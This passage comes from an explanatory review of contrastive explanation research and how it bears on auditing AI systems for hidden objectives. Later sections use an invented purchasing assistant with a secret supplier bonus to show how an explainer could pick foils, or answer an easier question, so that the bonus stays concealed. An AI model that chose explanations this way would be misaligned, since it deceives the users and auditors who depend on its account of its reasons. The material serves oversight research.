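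Counting matches hides how people's answers were spread across the options. If people split 60 to 40 between two foils, a model that picks the more popular one every time counts as a match, though it would misread two askers in five. Besch and Gerstenberg therefore also calculated the cross-entropy between the human and model distributions:

H(p, q) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln q<sub>i</sub>

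Here p<sub>i</sub> is the proportion of people who chose option i, and q<sub>i</sub> is the proportion of the model's answers that did. Lower scores are better, and a model scores much worse if it almost never gives an answer that many people chose. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave 0.86. The models scored 1.65 (Llama), 1.75 (GPT-5.2), 2.10 (Mistral) and 2.63 (Qwen). Choosing each option a third of the time would score ln 3, about 1.10, which is better than all four models. So even the models that usually found the most popular foil were poor at representing how much people disagree about it.

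The models' choices of foil were also only loosely related to their other answers. Hindsight judgments accounted for 67% of the variation in people's foil choices, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Llama, 16% for Mistral and 3% for Qwen. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three cues predicted any model's foils better than assuming that all options were equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that some models choose foils much as people do but do not reliably base the choice on what they say could have happened.

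The researchers advise people who use chatbots to state the foil when they ask a why-question. The evidence comes from a narrow test of models that newer ones have since surpassed. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first, which the researchers suggest trying next. But stating the foil takes only a few words, and it would still be sensible if models became as good as people at inferring it, because people disagreed about many of the vignettes and no explainer can reliably recover a foil that the question leaves open.

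Besch and Gerstenberg also raise the possibility that explainers may tend to choose foils for which they can give a coherent explanation. This matters more for oversight because an assistant can avoid a hard question by answering an easier one, whether or not anyone intended it to. For example, it might interpret "Why A?" as "Why A rather than the most expensive supplier?"

### Using the nearest alternative

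Designers of explanation systems have tried several ways to supply a missing foil. One is to use the alternative nearest to the fact by the model's own measure. A decision tree, for instance, applies a series of tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, which holds the model's answer. Buçinca and colleagues describe methods that start from that leaf and choose the closest one with a different answer. Other methods use an example that resembles the input but belongs to another class.

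The nearest-alternative method works without any information about the asker, which is also its weakness. Buçinca and colleagues object that a foil chosen this way reflects the model's view of the task and may not match how people reason about it. If C came second in the purchasing assistant's ranking, the method would explain why A beat C, even to a buyer who had expected B. The correlation of 0.62 between closeness and foil choice gives the method little support, because it concerns closeness as people judge it, and two options that are close in a model's calculations can seem quite different to a buyer.

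### Covering every possible foil

A more cautious approach is to answer for all the foils the asker might have meant. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) does this for programs that reach conclusions by weighing arguments. Its example is a simplified version of software that helps Dutch police identify fraudulent online shops. The program concludes that a shop is fraudulent if a complaint has led to an investigation and the shop's web address is suspicious. Two arguments attack this conclusion directly. One is that the customer withdrew the complaint, so the rule calling for an investigation does not apply. The other is that the address appears in the chamber of commerce's register, so the rule about suspicious addresses does not apply.

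If the user names one of these two arguments as the foil, the program explains only why that one failed. If the user names neither, it treats both as foils and explains why each failed. Borg and Bex do not think one strategy can suit every application. When a program decides whether someone qualifies for a loan, the obvious foil is the opposite decision, but when it makes a medical diagnosis, the foil could be any of the other possible diseases.

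*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) develops a similar approach for belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that choose actions by working through a tree of goals and plans. Because a programmer writes the tree, an explanation can cite the goals, conditions and preferences that the program actually used, but language models provide no such record.

In Winikoff's main example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons:

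- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- a staff card was available;
- it had its own card;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred using its own card to borrowing a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When someone asks "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", Winikoff's method removes the reasons that apply equally to both options, leaving only that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The method also leaves out the conditions for the agent's earlier actions because, Winikoff reasons, someone who asks about one action probably found everything before it unsurprising.

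When the asker states no foil, the program first identifies the valid ones. A valid foil is an action that the agent did not take but could have taken in place of the fact. In practice, Winikoff requires that the two actions lie on different branches of a choice in the tree and that each could be the first step on its branch. The answer is then the union of the answers for all valid foils:

E(X/?) = ⋃<sub>f ∈ vf(X)</sub> E(X/f)

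where X is the fact, vf(X) is the set of valid foils and E(X/f) is the set of reasons for X rather than f. The program leaves out a reason only if it would leave it out for every valid foil.

Answering for every candidate foil guarantees that the asker receives the relevant reasons, provided that the intended foil is among the candidates, but the answer can be long. By Winikoff's definitions, the coffee agent could also have begun by walking to Ann's office or to the shop, so the question about the card has three valid foils. The combined answer for all three contains the same six reasons as the full explanation, so the contrast doesn't shorten it. When the foil is stated, the explanation can be much shorter. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant once the full explanation exceeded ten reasons, even as the full explanation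 grew longer.

Winikoff also tested explanations on people, using a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. After he excluded careless and inconsistent responses, 104 participants remained. Each saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Those who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones. On a five-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Neither type produced significantly more trust than giving no explanation.

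When participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two of the six situations and the full one in two others. Winikoff suggests that a mismatched foil may account for one of the preferences for the full explanation. The robot's contrastive explanation covered why it had turned the pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, since that would have been a reason for either method. Participants who had never thought of tossing the pancake may have wanted to know why the robot was turning it at all. Like Besch and Gerstenberg, Winikoff concludes that users should be able to state the foil.

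### Letting the user supply the foil

*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning system built around this idea, which helps a fire chief plan the response to a fire in Tempe, Arizona. If the chief expected a different plan, they can enter a list of actions as a foil and ask why the system did not include those actions.

The system assumes that the disagreement arises because the chief's model of the task, M<sub>H</sub>, differs from its own, M<sub>R</sub>. It looks for the smallest set of corrections E that would make the chief agree that the foil is no better than the suggested plan:

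minimise |E| subject to C(π′, M<sub>H</sub> + E) ≥ C*<sub>R</sub> for every plan π′ that the chief expected

Here C is the cost of a plan, and C*<sub>R</sub> is the cost of the best plan in the system's model. RADAR-X mainly uses a stricter version, in which the corrections must show that no plan containing the foil could work.

In the main example, the chief wants to send both small and big fire engines, and to both post on social media and address the press. Neither pair is possible in the system's model. Sending the small engines rules out the big ones, and a social media post rules out a separate press address because reporters will pick up the news from the post. The system's minimal explanation includes only the media conflict and leaves out the engines, because one conflict is enough to show that the list as a whole cannot work. An overseer should expect similar omissions from any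 system that gives minimal explanations, since one reason may be enough to refute a foil even if the system had several.

RADAR-X then uses the foil to suggest a better plan, since the chief's list probably includes things the chief wants. It can find a feasible plan that keeps as many of the listed actions as possible, though this may drop the ones the chief cares about most. It can instead show the chief which actions conflict and ask which to remove, or show the largest combinations of listed actions that would work and let the chief choose one. With two conflicts in the list, each of these two interactive methods took about 30 seconds to compute.

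The foil gives the system information about the user. This helps if the system serves the user's interests, but a system with other aims could use the same information to choose answers that serve those aims.

Valmeekam and colleagues also examined whether people want to name a foil. They asked 35 students to choose a plan for a delivery problem, then showed them a different plan suggested by the system. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own plan. The other 20 asked why it had suggested its plan as opposed to all others. This is some evidence that people who ask why don't always have one particular alternative in mind, especially since these students had just chosen one themselves. Valmeekam and colleagues expect experts with more at stake to name foils more often, but did not test this.

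### Predicting what the user would have chosen

Buçinca and colleagues wanted a foil that matches the user's thinking without requiring the user to enter one. They trained a separate model to predict what people would choose and used its prediction as the foil.

Their task was to pick the best of seven forms of exercise for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, gets little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, with the explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

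The system scores each exercise y for a person x on several features, such as intensity and flexibility, and adds the scores up using a set of weights. One set, w<sub>e</sub>, comes from the judgments of an exercise scientist. Another, w<sub>h</sub>, comes from choices that laypeople made without help. The foil is the exercise with the highest score under the laypeople's weights, leaving out the one the AI recommended:

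y<sub>foil</sub> = argmax<sub>y ≠ y<sub>fact</sub></sub> w<sub>h</sub> · g(x, y)

where g(x, y) lists how well the exercise suits the person on each feature. The system then compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights:

Δ = w<sub>e</sub> ∘ g(x, y<sub>fact</sub>) − w<sub>e</sub> ∘ g(x, y<sub>foil</sub>)

The symbol ∘ means that each weight multiplies its own feature. A positive entry in Δ is a reason for the recommendation, and a negative entry is a reason for the foil. If the exercises score equally on a feature, that feature is left out, as Lipton's difference condition would require. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the remaining features into readable text.

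The experiment had five conditions. The first group had no AI. The second saw an ordinary one-sided explanation, which listed all the reasons for the AI's recommendation. The third saw a contrastive explanation with a predicted foil, and the fourth saw one with a random foil. The fifth made their own choice first, and that choice served as the foil unless it matched the AI's, in which case they saw a one-sided explanation.

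All participants completed five tasks without help, then 14 in their assigned condition, then five more without help. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning by the share of correct answers in the final five tasks, adjusted for performance in the first five. They excluded participants who answered too quickly, too slowly or with little apparent attention, leaving 628 of about 800.

| Condition | Correct answers without help afterwards | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
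|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, participant's own choice as foil | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

Participants who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). All three contrastive groups also learned significantly more than the group without AI, while the one-sided group did not. The evidence that the choice of foil mattered is weaker. The advantage of predicted foils over random ones was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and their advantage over foils based on participants' own choices was not significant. Foils based on participants' own choices were not significantly better than one-sided explanations either.

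Buçinca and colleagues think the random foils did fairly well because almost every exercise on the list had some merit. In medicine, a treatment chosen at random would often be absurd. They also note that laypeople's choices varied widely, so a single model of the average person must often have predicted the wrong foil. A model fitted to each user might do better.

More surprisingly, participants' own choices did not make better foils than predicted ones, even though using them required no prediction. The way the system presented them may have mattered. Participants whose own choices served as foils felt less competent and less free in their decisions than those who saw predicted foils, perhaps because the AI seemed to criticise each choice they made. However, these feelings are a poor guide to the benefit, since how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

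While the AI was helping, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants chose correctly 58% of the time with one-sided explanations, 56% with predicted foils and 57% with their own choices as foils, compared with 31% without AI.

The experiment measured how much people learned about exercise. It did not test whether a foil helps people detect a bad objective, and the simulated AI had no bad objective. However, the researchers made the AI recommend the wrong exercise in more than a quarter of the tasks. The results in those tasks are less encouraging for oversight, because participants who saw contrastive explanations followed the bad advice about as often as those who saw one-sided ones, as the table shows.

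Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to the foils. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose by mistake, and the foil was an even worse exercise. Participants therefore had no foil that would have shown them what was wrong with the AI's recommendation.

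## Computing why a model gave one output rather than another

To compute an answer that satisfies Lipton's difference condition, a program needs a definition of a cause and a way to compare what happened with what would have produced the foil. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) provides both, building on the causal models of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

### Contrastive causes in a known causal model

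A causal model consists of variables and functions. Factors outside the model set the values of some variables, called exogenous. Every other variable has a function that computes its value from the rest. Anyone who knows the functions can work out what would have happened if one variable had been different, by changing its value and recalculating everything that depends on it.

Suppose that some variables X had the values x and that an event φ occurred. On the definition Miller uses, X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

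- X = x and φ both hold in the actual situation;
- giving X other values, while holding some of the remaining variables at their actual values, would have prevented φ;
- no smaller part of X = x meets these two conditions.

A partial cause is any part of an actual cause.

Miller's running example is a program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies from a table of their features. In the table, bees and flies both have six legs and five compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. If a picture matches nothing in the table, the program outputs "unknown".

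For the question "why φ rather than ψ?", Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair:

⟨X = x, X = y⟩

Here X = x is a partial cause of the fact φ, and X = y would be a partial cause of the foil ψ in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. Each variable in X must have different values in x and y (the difference condition), and X must include as many variables as these requirements permit. For example, the program answered "bee" rather than "fly" because the animal has a stinger instead of none, and four wings instead of two. Having six legs was also a cause of the answer "bee", since any other number would have led to "unknown", but it is not part of the contrast because a fly has six legs too.

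Miller proves that replacing all the actual values in the contrast with the foil's values makes the foil occur, but replacing only some of them may not. For example, removing only the stinger would change the answer to "unknown" rather than "fly", because no insect in the table has four wings and no stinger.

In another of Miller's examples, a program labels a picture as a crow. If asked why, it might highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But someone who asks why the program labelled it a crow instead of a magpie already knows that the picture shows a bird. Miller's suggested answer mentions only how a magpie differs, such as its white colouring and larger wingspan.

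Miller calls these questions counterfactual because their foil is hypothetical. He distinguishes them from bi-factual questions, which ask why φ happened in one situation but ψ in another. Since both events occurred, the second half of the pair must be a partial cause of ψ in the second situation. The two situations can also involve different models. If a program's answer changed after an update, the contrastive cause may be a change in the function rather than in the input. An auditor asks a bi-factual question when a matched pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the respect under test, produces different outputs. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions.

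Miller also shows that a contrastive cause of φ rather than ψ is an ordinary cause of φ in a model restricted so that exactly one of the two must happen. This is close to Hitchcock's proposal that asking "why P rather than Q" presupposes "either P or Q". If the model cannot produce the foil under any circumstances, there is no contrastive cause, and the answer should be that the foil was impossible.

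The definition assumes "an explainer with complete knowledge", who only has to decide what to tell the explainee. Miller points out that a learned classifier can still fit it, because having eight legs causes the program to output "spider" even though it doesn't cause an animal to be a spider. The causal graph is easy to draw when there are only a handful of named features. The developer of a large language model also literally has every function, because the model's weights specify all the arithmetic. But the variables in that arithmetic are billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody knows how to translate all of them into features like "number of wings".

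### Programs with explicit rules and goals

When people have written down a program's structure, the program can compute contrasts exactly. In *Rethinking Explanations*, Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do this for knowledge bases, which store facts and rules and draw conclusions from them. In their example, a company hires qualified AI experts. Anyone who publishes on an AI topic or works in AI counts as an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. Bob asks why the company hired Alice and not him.

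The program finds a smallest set of facts and rules that implies that the company hires Alice. It then looks for facts that would imply the same for Bob if they were true. He could publish on machine learning or work in it. The first possibility uses the same rule as Alice's case, so the two cases differ only in the subject Alice and Bob publish on. Mahmood and colleagues argue that separate answers to "why Alice?" and "why not Bob?" may have nothing in common, which leaves Bob to work out the difference himself. Matching the two answers rule by rule also defines, at least in a system like this one, what counts as a counterpart, which Lipton left open.

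The choices of planning programs, which select actions to reach a goal, can be explained in another way, by citing their goals. The preprint of Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives an example with two available actions. One achieves goals G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>3</sub>, and the other achieves G<sub>2</sub> and G<sub>3</sub>. The planner's goals are G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>3</sub>. It picks the first action rather than the second because G<sub>1</sub> is one of its goals and G<sub>2</sub> is not. The explanation leaves out G<sub>3</sub> because both actions would achieve it. The contrastive question does reveal an objective here, but only because the planner's goals are variables in a causal graph that the explainer already has.

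Benjamin Krarup and colleagues, whose work Miller cites, answer such questions by adding the user's foil to the planning problem as a constraint and running the planner again. If the user asks why a delivery van visits the depot before the hospital, the program requires the hospital to come first, computes a new plan and compares it with the original. The new plan might take 40 minutes longer, which would answer the question, or there might be no plan that satisfies the constraint. RADAR-X, the fire-response planner, also starts from the user's foil, but it looks for mistaken beliefs that led the user to expect that foil.

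An overseer can compare the two plans by measures other than the planner's own. If the plan with the hospital first is faster, cheaper and no riskier, but the planner still ranks it lower, something else must be affecting the ranking. The method requires a planner that follows the constraints it is given. A language model told to recommend supplier B will usually do so, but its reply may not show how it would have weighed the offers without that instruction.

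### Dividing the difference between two logits

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, by Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig, introduced contrastive versions of three existing methods for explaining language models. None needs a causal graph. Each scores every input token by its effect on Δℓ = ℓ(A) − ℓ(B), the logit of the token the model chose (A) minus the logit of the foil (B).

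A language model represents each input token i as a list of numbers x<sub>i</sub>, called its embedding. The gradient of Δℓ with respect to x<sub>i</sub>, written ∇<sub>i</sub>Δℓ, gives the rate at which the difference would change if those numbers changed slightly. The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of its entries:

S<sub>GN</sub>(i) = ‖∇<sub>i</sub>Δℓ‖<sub>1</sub>

A high score means that Δℓ is sensitive to the token, but not whether the token favours A or B. Contrastive gradient × input does indicate the direction, because it multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself:

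S<sub>GI</sub>(i) = ∇<sub>i</sub>Δℓ · x<sub>i</sub>

A positive score counts towards A and a negative one towards B. Contrastive input erasure sets the token's embedding to zero, runs the model again and measures how far the difference falls:

S<sub>E</sub>(i) = Δℓ(x) − Δℓ(x<sub>¬i</sub>)

where x is the full input and x<sub>¬i</sub> is the input with token i erased. Erasure measures a change that the gradient methods only estimate, but it needs an extra run of the model for every token.

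The sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completed with "barking", shows how erasure works. The logits in this table are invented.

| Input | barking | crying | walking | Fall in "barking" | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 9 | 6 | 7 | – | – | – |
| "from" erased | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" erased | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
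| "stop" erased | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the full sentence, "barking" leads "crying" by 3. Without "dog", the two are level, so "dog" scores 3 − 0 = 3. "Walking" also suits dogs and loses almost as much as "barking" when "dog" is removed, so "dog" scores only 0.5 against "walking". The model's preference for "barking" over "walking" depends mainly on "stop", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking. Without a foil, "from" would seem the most important word because it makes a verb ending in "-ing" likely, but it does so equally for all three candidates. Yin and Neubig's computed scores for GPT-2 follow the same pattern, with "dog" favouring "barking" over "crying" and "stop" favouring it over "walking".

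Contrastive gradients and erasure can both mislead. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that contrastive gradients contain a linear approximation error. They extend the slope at one point in a straight line, but the model's response may curve. Erasure avoids this error but can miss information that appears twice. If supplier A's name is in both the heading and the signature of its offer, erasing only one might change nothing, so each would score zero even if the name decided the recommendation.

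### Evidence that the scores are informative

Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. They wrote rules to identify the deciding word for five grammatical phenomena, then checked how highly each method ranked that word in GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo.

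The contrastive versions generally ranked the deciding word higher than the ordinary versions did, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the word being predicted. This is encouraging for the purchasing assistant, which may make its recommendation pages after reading a supplier's name. However, the test assumes that the models rely on the grammatically deciding word. If a model reached the right answer some other way, a method that faithfully showed this would score low.

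A second experiment tested whether the scores help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They made 4,000 guesses, some without an explanation and the rest with one of four kinds of explanation. GPT-2 was right in half of the examples, so participants could not do well just by choosing the correct word.

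| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised participants' accuracy by about one and a half percentage points for both methods, which Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. The improvement came mostly from examples in which GPT-2 was wrong, which are the cases an overseer most needs to anticipate, but even with a foil participants did little better than chance on them. The foil also made people much more likely to call an erasure explanation useful, even though it improved their accuracy only slightly.

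Yin and Neubig then studied how the explanation changes with the foil. They paired each of a set of common target words with 10,000 foils and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. When the target was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns. When it was "man", one group included "fruit", "ship" and "glass". So the model tends to use the same evidence to reject similar foils. An overseer who has asked about one foil in a group will probably learn little from asking about the others.

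### Projecting onto the difference between two outputs

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), look inside the model instead of scoring input tokens. They study classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels. Just before its final step, a classifier has turned the input into a list of numbers h. It calculates the score of each label by multiplying h by that label's own list of weights, w. The difference between the scores of A and B is therefore

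Δℓ = (w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>) · h

If u = w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>, then only the part of h that points along u affects the choice between A and B. Projecting h onto u keeps that part and discards the rest:

C(h) = ((u · h) / (u · u)) u

The projection leaves Δℓ unchanged, since u · C(h) = u · h.

The projected list does not show which part of the input produced it. To find out, Jacovi and colleagues remove a candidate feature, apply the projection, and compare the probabilities of the two labels before and after the removal. The researcher has to propose the candidates, so an audit of the purchasing assistant using this method would detect the influence of a supplier's name only if somebody thought to test for it.

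### Searching for an edit that produces the foil

Another approach is to change the input until the model gives the foil. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a method that automates the search for such a change. In one example, a model reads a letter and answers a question about how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home. It answers "by train", and the foil is "on foot". The letter says that Linda and her husband will meet the visitors "at the train station". MiCE replaces this phrase with "at your home on foot" and changes one other word, and the model then answers "on foot". If the foil were "by car", the edit would be different.

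MiCE uses a second language model as an editor. The researchers train the editor to fill gaps in texts, given the label that the completed text should receive. To explain an answer, the program blanks out the words with the largest gradients, gives the editor the foil as the label, and has it fill the gaps. It tries blanking out different proportions of the text, up to 55%, and keeps the most promising versions. The search ends when an edited text makes the model output the foil. The editor writes natural text, so the model's answer is less likely to change merely because the input has become strange, as it might when erasure sets a word to zero.

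Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, newsgroup posts and reading-comprehension questions, using the model's second choice as the foil. Its edits made the model output the foil for all the film reviews, 99% of the newsgroup posts and 92% to 95% of the reading questions. The edits changed 17% to 34% of the words on average, so many were far from small. The search also does not guarantee that an edit is minimal, since part of it might have been enough to produce the foil.

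Several good edits may also exist for the same contrast, so an explanation that gives one of them may leave out others. For 76 film reviews, the researchers compared MiCE's edits with human edits that also reversed the model's answer. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed.

The model had apparently learned to trust a review's numerical rating over its text, which its developers would not have wanted. One review ended with the rating "7/10". When MiCE changed this to "4/10", the model classified the review as negative, although the rest of the text was still overwhelmingly positive. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews for which MiCE had found an edit of at most 5% of the words. MiCE had replaced numerical ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict.

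A single edit showed that the rating mattered in one review, but only the pattern across hundreds of edits showed that the model was following a general rule. That rule was a shortcut, not an objective, but an auditor could look for the influence of a supplier's name in the same way, by collecting small edits that change the recommendation and counting which words recur.

### Contrastive attribution on realistic tasks

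The models in Yin and Neubig's experiments were small even for 2022, and the sentences were short. Tan and colleagues apply the logit difference to errors on standard tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. The agent tasks' inputs average about 12,000 tokens. The models they test are still small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Their method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with Δℓ at the output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the credit among the parts of the layer before, until the credit reaches the input tokens. In one example, a user asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. Applying the method to the choice of the comma over "and" shows that the word "commas" in the instruction did not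 count against the comma, although it should have. In a larger model from the same family, the word did count against it.

Tan and colleagues tested the scores on 60 errors by masking the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the model abandoned the wrong token. This always worked, and took 1.7 masked tokens on average. With ordinary gradients, it took 3.7 tokens and worked in 97% of cases. The test does not require the model to switch to the foil, so the masked tokens may not be the ones that led it to choose A over B.

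For most errors, the researchers could not find a suitable foil. The fact was the first token at which the model's output went wrong, and the foil had to be a token that would lead the model to a correct answer if it replaced the fact. This requirement and some further checks left usable pairs for 41% of the mathematical errors and only 17% to 21% of the others. On the agent and instruction tasks, the researchers excluded about two-thirds of the errors because no suitable foil existed.

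Even with a usable pair, the method left many mathematical errors unexplained, though it usually succeeded on the other three tests. One model calculated 1.0175<sup>20</sup> and wrote a 0 where the next digit should have been 1. No word in the question accounts for this slip, which probably arose during the multiplication. Interpreting the results also takes judgement. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on whether the scores explained an error in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the test. Afterwards they agreed in 88% of the coding cases they labelled.

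Tan and colleagues also tried other foils for 12 of the errors. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This fits Yin and Neubig's finding that similar foils require similar evidence. But the sample is small, and the foils for each error were all plausible corrections of it. Foils that differ as much as "crying" and "walking" might have changed the results more.

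### Contrasts between long answers

The purchasing assistant may write a page of analysis before it names a supplier. That analysis may already have determined the choice by the time the assistant writes "A", and a contrast between the tokens "A" and "B" would then attribute the choice mostly to the analysis. The important choice may have come much earlier, for instance when the assistant decided to prioritize reliability over price. Tan and colleagues turned off the models' written reasoning on three of their four tests to make errors easier to trace. When they turned it back on for 21 of the instruction errors, the output first went wrong at a different point in four of them. They suggest extending the method to contrasts between phrases or steps of reasoning.

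Some recent methods do attribute whole responses. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a stored response y to a prompt x by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

F(x; y) = Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>)

where y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the response before token t. It then masks part of the prompt and divides the resulting change in F among the masked tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also measures how much a prompt token adds to the probability of a whole response, but it treats the omitted token as unknown, so that any token in the vocabulary could have stood in its place.

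These methods compare two versions of the prompt, not two responses. A contrastive version could attribute the difference in score between a response recommending A and one recommending B, F(x; y<sub>A</sub>) − F(x; y<sub>B</sub>). But there are many ways to recommend B, and the result would depend on which text the auditor used. A longer text usually has a lower total probability, and the scores would reflect differences in tone or layout as well as the choice of supplier.

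*CELL your Model* (2024) lets the user specify a quality that the response should have or lack, such as fairness, instead of a particular alternative text. The method then looks for a small change to the prompt that alters the response in that respect. For the purchasing assistant, the quality could be recommending B, however the assistant words it. The method needs a way to judge whether each response has the quality, and any errors in that judgement carry over into the explanation.

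### From influential inputs to goals

An auditor might use one of these methods and find that supplier A's name accounts for much of the assistant's preference for A over B. This would not settle whether the assistant is promoting A's business, just as comparing two offers that differ only in the supplier's name would not. An explanation of Miller's planner could include a goal because the planner's goals were variables in a known graph. For a language model, attribution to the input can identify only tokens in that input, and attribution to internal states identifies numbers that people may not know how to interpret.

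A tendency that is always present is even harder to find this way, because there may be no word in the input to attribute it to. In one mathematical error, Tan and colleagues traced the model's preference for the wrong token mostly to the marker that begins every input, and hardly at all to the reasoning in the prompt. They interpret this as a bias built into the model. If an assistant had learned to favour expensive offers in general, the prices might get high scores, just as they would if it were trying to save money.

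## Which foils can reveal a hidden objective

An invented assistant with a known objective makes it possible to check exactly what each foil brings out. Let the letters A, B, C and so on now stand for individual offers, and let S be the supplier that the purchasing assistant favours. The assistant gives each offer a score and recommends the one with the highest:

Score = 2 × quality − price + 3 (only if the supplier is S)

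The company knows about the terms for quality and price. Nobody has disclosed the bonus of 3.

| Offer | Quality | Price | From S? | Score without the bonus | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | yes | 8 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 6 | no | 10 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 5 | no | 3 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 6 | no | 8 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 6 | yes | 6 | 9 |

The assistant recommends A. On quality and price alone, it would have recommended B. Subtracting each rejected offer's score from A's, term by term, gives a complete answer to "why A rather than this one?":

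| Foil | Quality | Price | Bonus | A's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −2 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| C | +6 | −1 | +3 | +8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| E | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

If the buyer asks about C, the assistant can truthfully reply that A is of better quality. The reply sounds complete because quality and price alone put A ahead by 5 points. It gives no hint of the bonus, which contributed the other 3 points of A's 8-point lead.

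B, by contrast, costs the same as A and is better, so only the bonus explains the choice, and an assistant that cites quality or price is saying something false. D differs from A only in the bonus. E also comes from S and carries the same bonus as A, so "better quality" is the complete answer under Lipton's difference condition. An explainer that could pick the foil and wanted to conceal the bonus would pick C or E.

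The assistant could also offer the counterfactual explanation "If A had cost over 1 more, I would have chosen B." This is true, because A's score would have dropped below 10. The explanation includes the revealing foil but mentions only price. An auditor who knows the declared weights can still use it to calculate the hidden bonus. On quality and price alone, A would have to cost 2 less than its actual price to tie with B, but the assistant keeps choosing A until it costs 1 more. The difference between these two prices is 3, the size of the bonus.

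### Systems built with separate reward terms

Splitting a preference into terms is an established technique in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. Such agents often estimate a Q-value for each action: the total future reward to expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the agent learn a separate Q-value for each type of reward c, such as fuel costs or a penalty for crashing. The overall value of action a in situation s is the sum

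Q(s, a) = Σ<sub>c</sub> Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a)

and the explanation of why the agent prefers a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>2</sub> is the list of differences

Δ<sub>c</sub>(s, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>) = Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a<sub>1</sub>) − Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a<sub>2</sub>)

The table of A's leads is the simplest case of this, with a single decision and three types of reward.

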